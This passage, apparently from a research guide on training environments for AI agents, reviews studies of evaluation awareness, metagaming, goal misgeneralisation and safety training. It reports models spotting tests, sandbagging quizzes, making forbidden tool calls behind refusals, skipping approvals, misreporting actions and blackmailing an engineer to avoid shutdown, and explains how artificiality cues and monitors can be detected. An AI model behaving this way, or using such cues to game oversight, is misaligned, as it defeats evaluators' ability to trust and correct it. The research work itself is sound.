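For this model, Wikipedia training scored 4 to 12 points higher than fictional training on the three tests built from the 2018 articles. Kabra and colleagues emphasise that fictional training did better on the newer tests. For the two Qwen models, that is true on average, but the result depends on which tests are included. One of the three newer tests is fictional, and on its counterpart with real names, Wikipedia training was slightly better in this run. FRAMES, which has questions of up to 15 hops, is the only test with real facts on which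 fictional training was clearly better.

For the other two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, Wikipedia training also stayed ahead on the newer tests, though by less than on the older ones. A couple of their Wikipedia runs broke down partway through, so the researchers had to use an earlier version of the model. Scores also varied by chance between stable runs. On MuSiQue, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.1 after one run on fictional data and about 42 after the other.

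These tests use real text, but in each one the model searches a supplied collection of documents instead of the open web, which makes searching easier. When Kabra and colleagues combined all the collections, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on fictional data lost about 2 points on average, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 5.

### Recalling instead of searching

The two SynthWorlds tests help explain why invented facts might be useful. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote every document in two versions. One uses real names and the other consistently replaces them with invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences and the links between documents are otherwise identical. A model's *knowledge advantage* is its score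 on the real version minus its score on the renamed one, which measures how much of its performance comes from already knowing the facts.

Without any documents, the models Gu and colleagues tested scored about 20 on the real questions and almost 0 on the renamed ones. Giving them all the relevant documents removed the difference, and some did better with invented names, so the renamed questions are no harder to reason about. In a second task, the agents had to get from one page to another by following links. With real names, when GPT-5-mini could see only the links, its reasoning in 48 per cent of steps mentioned something it hadn't yet seen on any page. Showing it the full pages reduced this to 35 per cent.

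An agent can also earn rewards by recalling answers instead of searching for them. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the question "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" It answers correctly from memory in two attempts, finds the answer by searching in two, and fails in four. The mean reward is 0.5, so all four correct attempts have an advantage of +0.5, and training reinforces recall and search equally. If the question is about an invented actor, the two attempts from memory fail. The mean reward falls to 0.25, so the searches have an advantage of +0.75 and the attempts from memory have an advantage of −0.25.

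Kabra and colleagues told every agent to rely only on the search results, but their reward checked only the answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the knowledge advantage was 8 points before training, 11 after training on Wikipedia and about 0 after training on fictional people. This pattern fits the explanation, but Phi-4-mini didn't show it. Its knowledge advantage was 7.0 points before training on fictional people and 8.4 afterwards, a change well within the margin of error.

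Recall is useful when facts are public and stable, which probably helps explain why training on Wikipedia led on the 2018 tests. Office work is closer to the renamed version, because a model can't have memorised refund tickets that arrived this morning. If a builder copies a famous retailer's published returns policy into the handbook, the agent may get through training from memory, without opening the handbook. An invented policy avoids this problem, as do the randomised limits described earlier.

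### Task structure and realistic content

Training in the fictional world led to better results on FRAMES than training on Wikipedia, even though the fictional articles were bare templates, so realistic prose and true facts evidently aren't necessary for learning to search. But the fictional world's questions had up to seven hops, while those in HotpotQA, one of the two sources of the Wikipedia training questions, have two. The comparison therefore changed both the content and the structure of the tasks, and the extra hops may explain some of the fictional world's advantage.

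In a further experiment, Kabra and colleagues changed the questions but kept the people and articles the same. Adding comparisons, such as which of two people is older, helped on real comparison questions but not on others. Another version added descriptive details, such as asking for the friend whose hobby is reading, which made transfer worse. A rare job or an exact date of birth often identified the right article at once, so the agent learned to paste the whole question into the search box.

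The agent trained with the extra details kept this habit on real questions. Asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte", it searched for the whole question, reworded it several times and gave the wrong song. An agent trained without the extra details searched first for the performer, Julian Lennon, then for the song, and correctly answered "Hey Jude".

This result and the Echoverse comparison both suggest that an agent benefits from tasks where one step depends on the result of an earlier one. That dependence may matter more than realistic content, at least for searching and browsing. This is compatible with the case for contextual fidelity, because what the agent should search for next depends on the links between the people in an article rather than on their names.

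Tests on real phone and web software also suggest that a good imitation can replace the original in training. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), human graders found that agents trained in synthetic apps succeeded at 42.28 per cent of tasks in real apps, compared with 40.94 per cent for agents trained in the real apps and about 36.9 per cent for untrained ones. These percentages fit a test of 149 tasks, in which the synthetic apps' lead would be only two tasks, so the two kinds of training probably did equally well. Replacing the grader that read the synthetic apps' internal state with a model that judged by appearance lowered the score. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that verifying generated websites before training improved transfer to three outside benchmarks, though less on tasks modelled on WebArena, an established set of simulated sites. An imitation's accuracy and its grader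 may therefore matter more than whether its contents are real.

However, search tasks leave out much of what makes office work difficult. The agents in the fictional world only read and couldn't spend money, break a rule or upset a colleague, so their results are no evidence that a builder can omit permissions and consequences. At the refund desk, a builder can probably invent the customers' names without harming the training, but leaving out the approval rule would harm it.

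A direct test would vary structure and content separately. For the refund desk, it would need four worlds:

| | Template tickets about invented customers | Real tickets with names and addresses replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **No approval rule** | Simple in both respects | Realistic text only |
| **Approval rule and supervisor** | Realistic structure only | Realistic in both respects |

Each template ticket would describe the same problem and order value as one of the real tickets, much as SynthWorlds pairs its documents. Researchers would train the same starting model at least three times in each of the four worlds, with the same budget. The trained agents would then propose actions for real tickets from a later month.

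If structure matters more, both worlds with the approval rule should produce agents that make few unauthorised payments, whichever tickets they trained on. If content matters more, agents trained on real tickets should do better with or without the rule. The effects of structure and content could also depend on each other. An agent may have learned to get approval for payments above 100 euros but miss the price in the middle of a long, angry email. In that case, only the world with both the rule and the real tickets would prepare it well.

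The test would need about 400 large orders to detect a difference of 7 percentage points in the rate of unauthorised payments. If one ticket in ten involves a large order, the archive would need about 4,000 tickets.

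## Testing whether the agent can tell that the world is artificial

An agent may do well in simulation and badly on real tickets because it has learned to behave one way in exercises and another in real work. Training grades only the exercises, and making the simulation deeper or more varied may not fix the problem.

Suppose every customer at the simulated refund desk has an email address ending in example.com. One policy requests approval before every refund above 100 euros. Another requests approval for these refunds only if the customer's address ends in example.com, and otherwise pays at once. Both earn a reward of 1 on every simulated ticket, so training does not favor either. In the real shop, no customer has such an address, so the second policy pays refunds above 100 euros without requesting approval.

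The address can work as an accidental clue even if the agent doesn't reason about exercises. A language model can also combine several weak clues and conclude that the customer doesn't exist. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Most research on it concerns safety tests, not training worlds, but builders simulate both in much the same way.

Some evidence suggests that models act on this recognition. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes an experiment on models' written reasoning. When the researchers removed passages in which a model recognised a test, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13 to 24 per cent. Inserting such passages into reasoning that lacked them lowered the rate from 24 to 18 per cent. Recognition was therefore only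 part of the reason for the models' good behaviour.

### Common signs of artifice

Simulated offices tend to have the same faults:

- **Templated records.** Fifty complaints open with the same sentence.
- **Placeholder details.** Customers have addresses at example.com, and the supplier is called Test Company.
- **Empty histories.** The shop has traded for five years, but its inbox starts this morning.
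- **Clues that are too convenient.** The handbook contains a single rule, and the ticket happens to require it.
- **Contradictions.** A file has different contents the second time the agent opens it.
- **Exam formats.** The request looks like a test question or asks for an answer in a file called solution.py.

Auriel writes in *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly* that models notice templated data, nonsense email addresses and server configurations copied from one scenario to the next. According to Auriel, they then search the web for the answer, exploit the grading criteria or make little effort. The post is a practitioner's account that gives no counts and compares no models, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

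Builders can't remove every sign that the world is artificial. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish recognition caused by the environment from recognition caused by the task. A tool that contradicts itself is a flaw in the environment, which a builder can fix. But asking a model to help retrain itself is suspicious however good the simulation is. A refund above 100 euros is ordinary, so builders should be able to fix most of the signs at the refund desk.

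Accurate details can also look false to a model. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn recalls that models were often confused about the date and took the correct date as proof that they were being tested. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected a story about its successor because it didn't believe that a model called o4 existed, so the testers had to change the story.

The domain of an email address can show the agent that nothing is at stake, which is a reason to restore some surface detail. The earlier rule of contextual fidelity would allow any domain, because the domain can't change whether a refund is right.

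### Four ways to measure recognition

| Measure | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated suspicion | Searches the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests | Misses anything the agent doesn't write |
| Single rating | Shows a model one transcript and asks whether it is real | Models call some real transcripts fake |
| Paired comparison | Shows a model one real and one simulated transcript and asks which is real | Depends on which real transcripts the researcher chose |
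| Internal probe | Looks for a difference in the model's internal activity | May pick up the topic or style |

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, prefer the paired comparison because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real programming sessions as tests when it rated transcripts one at a time. In a pair, this bias affects both transcripts. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the simulated transcript for the real one, so a rate of 50 per cent means the judge can't tell them apart.

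The judge knows that one of the two is artificial, but an agent working on a task has no such hint. The win rate therefore measures what a model can recognise when asked, which is probably more than it notices unprompted. Agents probably also notice more than they say, so their stated suspicions give a low estimate of what they notice.

### A worked test at the refund desk

The builder needs transcripts of the same agent, in the same harness, working on real and simulated tickets. For the real ones, a clerk can again carry out the agent's proposals. The procedure then has six steps:

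1. Pair the transcripts by type of problem, order value and length, so that the judge has to rely on the surroundings and not the task.
2. Treat both sides alike. If the builder has replaced real names with "[NAME]", the judge will spot the real transcripts by their brackets.
3. Ask a model which transcript in each pair is simulated and why, switching the order in half the pairs.
4. Calculate the win rate and count the reasons.
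5. Remove the most common signs, then check that every task still has a solution and that the grader still works.
6. Repeat with new transcripts, and keep some real ones back for a final test.

The real transcripts should include some mistakes and misconduct. Otherwise the judge can score well by labelling every transcript that shows bad behaviour as simulated. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore compares its tests with 30 real sessions, 10 of which contain misaligned behaviour.

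With 400 pairs in each round, the invented results might look like this:

| Round | Judge fooled | Win rate | Most common reason for a correct answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 6% | Addresses at example.com | Give customers varied, plausible addresses |
| 2 | 84 | 21% | No customer has ordered before | Generate earlier orders and messages |
| 3 | 152 | 38% | All complaints are clearly written | Add vague and rambling ones |
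| 4, with a better judge | 116 | 29% | The supervisor always replies in full sentences | Vary the supervisor's replies |

In round 4, the builder kept the round 3 world almost unchanged, apart from the complaints, but told the judge which signs to look for. The lower win rate suggests that some of the earlier improvement came from repairs that suited one particular judge. An agent that makes millions of attempts in this world may also find signs that a judge reading a few hundred transcripts missed.

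Some repairs, such as adding the earlier orders and the rambling complaints, also prepare the agent better for the job. Other repairs can damage the training world. For example, if the judge finds large refunds suspicious, the builder could raise the win rate by removing them, but that would also remove every ticket that requires approval.

### What the published methods achieved

Several groups have tested methods like this with Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more background to the scenarios and a filter that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated suspicion by a median of 47.3 per cent. But the changes also placed the temptations later in the scenario and among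 routine material, where some models never noticed them.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build on. The judge then mentioned "too clean" transcripts, odd user behavior and seemingly artificial pressure less often. Contradictory tool results became slightly more common, probably because the auditor had more detail to keep track of.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, automated the cycle of criticism and repair. The auditor drafts four versions of each message. Over two rounds, a copy of the model under test criticises each draft and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use.

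In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues started from real usage at OpenAI. For programming sessions, a language model simulated the tools' replies, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past replies and a read-only connection to network services. The researchers alternated for eight rounds between improving this simulator and improving the model that tried to detect it.

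People can also judge whether material is artificial. *OSynth* (2026), a collection of artificial workplace meetings, asked 24 people to pick out the artificial transcript in each pair.

| What the researchers improved | Judge | Win rate before | Win rate after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, tools and code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Each of the auditor's messages | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Ahlqvist and colleagues |
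| Each of the auditor's messages | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Ahlqvist and colleagues |
| Information behind the tool replies | A detector based on GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 49.5% | Williams and colleagues |
| Generation of meeting transcripts | People | 20.4% | 43.7% | *OSynth* |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each study used different real transcripts. Still, the simulation that came closest to 50 per cent, by Williams and colleagues, contained the least invented material. It kept the real conversation up to the user's latest message and simulated only what followed.

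They found the same pattern in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where they replaced only the last reply. A detector labelled 5.12 per cent of these as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of untouched conversations and at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from every group of traditional tests. Developers can use this method in a training world by starting tasks from de-identified real cases. But Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps the simulator less when the new model takes a different path, and an agent will often do so during training.

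High-stakes tasks remained recognisable as artificial. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, Kissane and colleagues found that using real prompts and tools left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the real prompts and tools raised it to 19.3 per cent. The judge was also more suspicious of real conversations that involved harmful requests, so a win rate of 50 per cent may be unattainable for some tasks.

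More realistic tests didn't change behaviour in a consistent direction. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with programming tests. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, three of the four models behaved worse in the more realistic scenarios and GPT-5.5 behaved better. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that the auditor announced openly but went along with some that were part of routine work. Opus 4.8 more often skipped required approvals and reported actions it hadn't taken.

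Recognition alone may not explain these changes, because the rewriting also made the scenarios longer and more gradual, and some drifted from their purpose. For GPT-5.5, a score for how well the scenario followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1.

### Reasoning about the grader

In a March 2026 study, OpenAI examined a part of o3's training that contained no alignment environments. Yet on separate alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over that training. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

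The *metagaming* that OpenAI measured is broader, and includes any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario's story. For example, an agent at the refund desk is metagaming if it considers whether a hidden program will compare the payments table with a reference answer, but not if it considers what the supervisor in the story will say. An agent can metagame without deciding whether the shop is real, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards.

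Metagaming rose on both alignment and capability tests. The model sometimes searched its files for a grader before doing anything else. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in a test about falsifying records, metagaming became more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

One experiment separated the effect of incentives from that of realism. A model took a quiz after reading, in one version, that scoring above a threshold would block its release and, in the other, that scoring below it would. The setting was otherwise the same, and both versions told the model that it was in an evaluation. During training, the model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the version that gave it a reason to underperform. Signs that the setting was artificial can't explain this difference, because both versions had the same ones.

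The later stages of training, including alignment training, had mixed effects:

| Test | Metagaming before these stages | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Reporting on an impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Quiz with a reason to underperform | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the quiz, deliberate underperformance also rose, from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent of attempts. In the records test, the fall in misconduct described earlier coincided with the fall in metagaming. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about the grader.

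### When the model stops mentioning tests

Penalising such remarks can teach an agent to stop writing them without stopping it from recognising the exercise. Suppose that eight agents all get approval correctly, and four of them write that the ticket looks like an exercise. If the builder sets the reward for those four to 0, their advantage is −0.5 while the other four get +0.5, and the remarks soon disappear. An agent that recognises the exercise and asks for approval only for that reason still earns the full reward, as long as it writes nothing about it. The measured rate can therefore fall to zero while the agent still behaves differently in the shop.

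In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked inside six openly available models for signs that they recognize when they are being evaluated. They recorded the models' internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, then measured where new prompts fell along it.

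In every model, this direction separated real chats from test questions with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. The score is the probability that a random real chat ranks as more real than a random test question, so guessing would score 0.5. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers did (the correlation was below 0.19).

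This is weaker evidence of hidden recognition than it may seem. The measure could be picking up differences in style and subject between real chats and test questions. Remarks about tests were so rare that they would be hard to predict from anything, and in four of the six models a random direction reached a higher correlation. Pushing the activity towards the evaluator side did make models mention tests more, so the signal seems somewhat connected to what they write. These results mean a builder can't take a model's silence about tests as proof that it hasn't recognised one, but they don't show that silent models usually have.

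### Unrealistic worlds, training pressure or growing ability

Auriel blames unrealistic worlds and recommends real documents, messy data and enough depth that cheating isn't the easiest option. The experiments partly support this view. Removing signs that a world is artificial reduces recognition, but there is less evidence that recognition leads to cheating or low effort. In most of the tests above, models that recognised the exercise behaved better. However, safety tests reward good behaviour, while a training world with a weak grader may reward cheating, so recognition could have the opposite effect there. Nobody has published an experiment that trains copies of one model in the same world with and without the obvious signs.

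Hobbhahn argues that awareness of being tested emerges from training itself. In one small training run, his team and OpenAI removed every example in which the model mentioned a test, but these mentions still became more common. He also notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was about as aware as Sonnet 4.5 despite a different training procedure. Knowing what a grader rewards is useful on almost any task, so reinforcement learning would favour it even in a well-built environment.

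The quiz with reversed incentives fits this explanation better than one based on realism alone. But the filtered run removed only the remarks, not the artificial environments, so it doesn't show that a realistic world would have produced the same result. Hobbhahn suspects that laboratories have many faulty environments in which cheating pays. However, Heidari and colleagues found that the internal signal was already present in two models before any fine-tuning. It grew stronger when the models learned from examples and then levelled off, so at least some of the ability to separate tests from real use seems to come from ordinary text.

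Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would keep a system unsure whether it is still in training, so that it always behaves as if someone were grading it. One objection is that reality differs from any feasible simulation in ways a capable system could check. The real world is large enough to have produced the system and its makers, it contains far more computing power than the system itself, and millions of people in it react to what the system does. A simulation would have to fake each of these features, and a more capable system would find more ways to test them.

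Current results fit the direction of this argument. When Ahlqvist and colleagues asked three Claude models to judge tests of themselves, the win rate was 66 per cent for Haiku 4.5, the smallest, 12 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 per cent for Opus 4.7. An extended version of their method improved the simulation and raised these rates to 83, 35 and 11 per cent, but Opus 4.7, the strongest model, was still hard to fool. Ability isn't the only factor, since the win rate was 14 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1 per cent for GPT-5.5 in a similar test.

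Everyday tasks show a similar trend. Souly and colleagues had models compare real programming sessions with simulations of the same tasks. The best 2025 model correctly identified the simulation 62 per cent of the time, giving the simulation a win rate of 38 per cent. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' version of this test, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20 per cent when either of their two methods was used alone. The two studies used different simulators and different real sessions, so newer models' ability may account for only part of the gap.

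Williams and colleagues' near-perfect score is the best evidence against the pessimistic view, but they simulated only the end of a real session, and their detector was no more advanced than the models it judged. The pessimistic view is also about systems far more advanced than current ones, which no experiment can test yet.

These explanations are compatible. Realism affects how many signs of artificiality there are, ability affects how many of them a model can find, and training affects how often it looks. In OpenAI's study, the model's remarks about tests increased tenfold, but its ability to tell real transcripts from tests did not improve significantly. The model seems to have developed a stronger habit of looking for signs, which more realistic details, such as better email addresses, won't remove.

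Hobbhahn says realistic tests always have "an expiration date", since later models will recognize them as tests. Removing the obvious signs is still worthwhile when it takes little effort, and it removes accidental clues that even a simple policy could exploit. But training should not depend on a perfect disguise. An agent that learns that its world may always be fake could also start to doubt that real environments are real.

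### Testing the effect on behaviour

A builder can also measure directly whether a sign of artificiality changes the agent's behavior. Suppose the builder makes two copies of each of 400 simulated tickets for large orders, identical except that one has an address at example.com and the other has a plausible address. If the agent gets approval on 98 per cent of the tickets with placeholder addresses and 90 per cent of the others, the 8-point difference is far larger than chance would explain, and the agent's caution depends partly on the address. Training on both kinds of address with the same grader would remove the advantage of relying on that sign.

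The same test works with explicit labels, such as "this is a training exercise" in one copy and "this is the live shop" in the other. If the agent's results differ between the copies, that is a clear warning. Equal results are less informative, because an agent that recognises the simulation from other signs will ignore both labels. The only way to see what such an agent does outside the exercise is to supervise it on real tickets.

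## Safe behaviour that does not carry over to unfamiliar settings

An agent can behave well in training and badly elsewhere even if it doesn't suspect that either setting is artificial. If two aims earn the same reward throughout training, the reward doesn't determine which one the agent learns, and nobody finds out until the agent enters a new setting where the two aims lead to different behaviour. Researchers call the failure *goal misgeneralisation* when the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong aim.

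### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

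The reward was correct, since agents earned it only by getting the coin. But a reward for reaching the end of the level would have given each training attempt the same score as the coin reward did, so training couldn't favour getting the coin over reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever aim is easier, and running to the right is easier than looking for a coin.

A success rate can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal in an unfamiliar setting. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 different levels got the displaced coin 59.13 per cent of the time, but a baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time, since an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept running to the right after passing it. It had learned to cope with new obstacles, but the coin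 was in the same place in all 100,000 training levels.

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. An agent that ignores the coin and misses it in about 45 per cent of those levels loses less than 1 per cent of its total reward. This small loss can be enough to change the agent's behaviour because ignoring the coin earns no extra reward in the other 98 per cent of levels.

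The 2 per cent figure isn't a general rule. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level taught the agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, the agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese had been spread over quite a large area.

### From refusing in words to refusing in deeds

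Safety training for chatbots leaves a similar ambiguity. In a conversation without tools, the model can only write, so "write a refusal when a request is harmful" and "don't cause harm" earn the same reward. A model with tools can write a refusal and still use those tools to cause harm.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with harmful requests in six regulated fields. Every model sometimes called a forbidden function but ended with a refusal. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) required it to check that each action was authorised. The benchmark included about 4,500 harmful requests with that prompt, so the rate is roughly 5 per cent if the count covers all of them.

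Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. The scoring covers only the model's final message, so they include cases where a model looks up patient records and then declines to share them, though the lookup itself may be a breach. Blocking the forbidden calls reduced leaks, but the models did not attempt fewer of those calls.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap differently. They gave five openly available models matched versions of the same harmful request, one in plain chat and others with tools. They then looked only at requests that the model had refused in chat, and counted how often the ordinary version with tools led to an unsafe call:

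| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a refusal in chat | The same, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R's rate is low partly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The wording also explains some of the gap, because the versions with tools named specific functions, while the chat versions named none.

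The researchers also measured an internal signal associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13 to 90 per cent of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling tools at all. The models' refusals in chat evidently don't reflect a general habit of choosing safe actions.

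### Why Claude misbehaved in simulated offices

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which an agent reads a fictional company's email and learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut the agent down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 per cent of attempts, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's account of how it changed its training afterwards.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for unsafe behaviour in unfamiliar settings. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or training for other skills might have encouraged it. Safety training might also have failed to cover such settings, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about disloyal machines.

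Kutasov and colleagues favour the third explanation. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of that training on a smaller model, misconduct fell only slightly and soon levelled off. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that training had tied good conduct partly to that character. Further reinforcement learning on safety tasks reduced misconduct, which is hard to explain if the rewards had been causing it.

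If this diagnosis is right, Claude's failure differs slightly from the CoinRun agent's. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong aim during training, while Claude kept older tendencies that its safety training hadn't reached. In both cases, the training reward contained no information about the setting where the agent failed.

### Reasons, advice and stories

The team generated training scenarios that resembled the tests. In these scenarios, called *honeypots*, an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing system. The team kept only the attempts in which the model resisted, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Training on about 10,000 examples, or 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone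 for a crime.

Next, they generated the answers with an extra instruction to think carefully about rules, honesty and human authority, and removed that instruction before training. The model chose the same actions but now explained why the unethical option was wrong. Misconduct fell to about 3 per cent. This fits the earlier experiment on reward hacking, in which models also seemed to learn from the reasoning that accompanied an action.

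In the third dataset, a person asks the model for advice about a reasonable goal that they could achieve by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The dataset contains no honeypots. In one example, a security architect at a power company wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

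| Training material | Amount | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Imitation tests, good actions only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Imitation tests, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | – | 19% |

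The advice data worked as well as the largest set of imitations with about one twenty-eighth as much material. It also produced the best score for overall misconduct on a broader automated assessment, where the imitations had helped little. A model trained on imitations can therefore pass the test and still have the underlying fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

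In the final step, a copy of Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and rewrote the answer. The last row shows that most of the benefit disappeared without that step, so the quality of the answers mattered a lot.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related experiment, more than 300 million tokens of such documents lowered it from over 60 to 25 per cent, and adding more still helped at 350 million. Training on the documents took far more text than training on the advice, though the two experiments used different tests and starting models, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

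Outside evidence supports this method in a simpler setting. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1 per cent synthetic documents about AIs behaving well. On questions with one good and one bad option, the share of bad choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent. On questions with no matching documents in training, it fell from 40 to 6 per cent. After identical fine-tuning for chat, and with a prompt asking for good conduct, the model trained on these documents chose badly in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But these models only picked an answer, and the studies of tool use show how far a model's words can differ from its actions.

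Later training could have erased such gains. To check, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small model, one with ordinary fine-tuning and three with constitution documents and different sets of conversations. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning on safety tasks. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better than the others. Their report gives no percentages for this comparison, and Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning.

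### Tools that nobody needs

One experiment changed the training environments directly. The original safety environments covered many subjects, but in nearly all of them the system prompt was short or absent, and a user either made a harmful request or tried to trick the model into fulfilling one.

Kutasov and colleagues left each user's message unchanged but added definitions of tools the model could call and a longer, more varied system prompt, which might describe circumstances that seemed to make the harmful request acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation, so the model got no practice in working alone or in deciding what to do with a dangerous tool.

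An early version of Claude Sonnet 4 was trained by reinforcement learning on several mixtures of environments. When the mixture included some of the altered environments, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests. The results section calls the difference "small but significant", while the introduction says that the added tools substantially reduced misconduct. Neither gives a percentage. The wording in the results section is safer because it describes what was measured, the speed of improvement during training. The tools and system prompts were changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

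An irrelevant tool doesn't change whether the model should help with a harmful request, so the definition of contextual fidelity allows a builder to leave it out. But if no safety task includes tools, the model sees good conduct only in plain chat and may learn to behave well only in that format. Including tools in some safety tasks can teach the model to ignore them when deciding whether to help.

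This is useful because adding a list of functions to an existing task takes far less work than building an office. However, the experiment doesn't establish that a list is all the context an agent needs, because it included no comparison with safety tasks in which the tools worked and the wrong call had consequences.

To train an agent not to issue refunds without approval, an environment needs at least a working refund tool, a record of what the tool did and a grader that checks the record. Suppose a customer demands an immediate refund of 300 euros. In all eight attempts, the agent writes that it needs approval first, but in four of them it calls the refund function anyway. If the grader reads only the message, all eight attempts receive a reward of 1, every advantage is 0 and training does not discourage the unapproved refunds. If the function changes a database and the grader reads it,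 the four attempts without a refund have an advantage of +0.5 and the other four have −0.5.

The advice data had a much larger effect than adding tools, even though it contained none. This also fits poorly with Anthropic's diagnosis. If safety training's main fault had been a lack of tools, adding them might have helped most. Unused tools may be a poor substitute for real agent work, or the training may have mostly lacked the reasons for good conduct. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

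### How far to trust the tests

Anthropic designed the tests, trained the models and measured the results. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose initial training on text ended before the blackmail scenario became public and so couldn't have included it, though later models' training may have. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were also trained on imitations of it.

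The scenarios are artificial too, so a low rate of misbehaviour may be partly due to the model recognising the test. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the original study, the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real.

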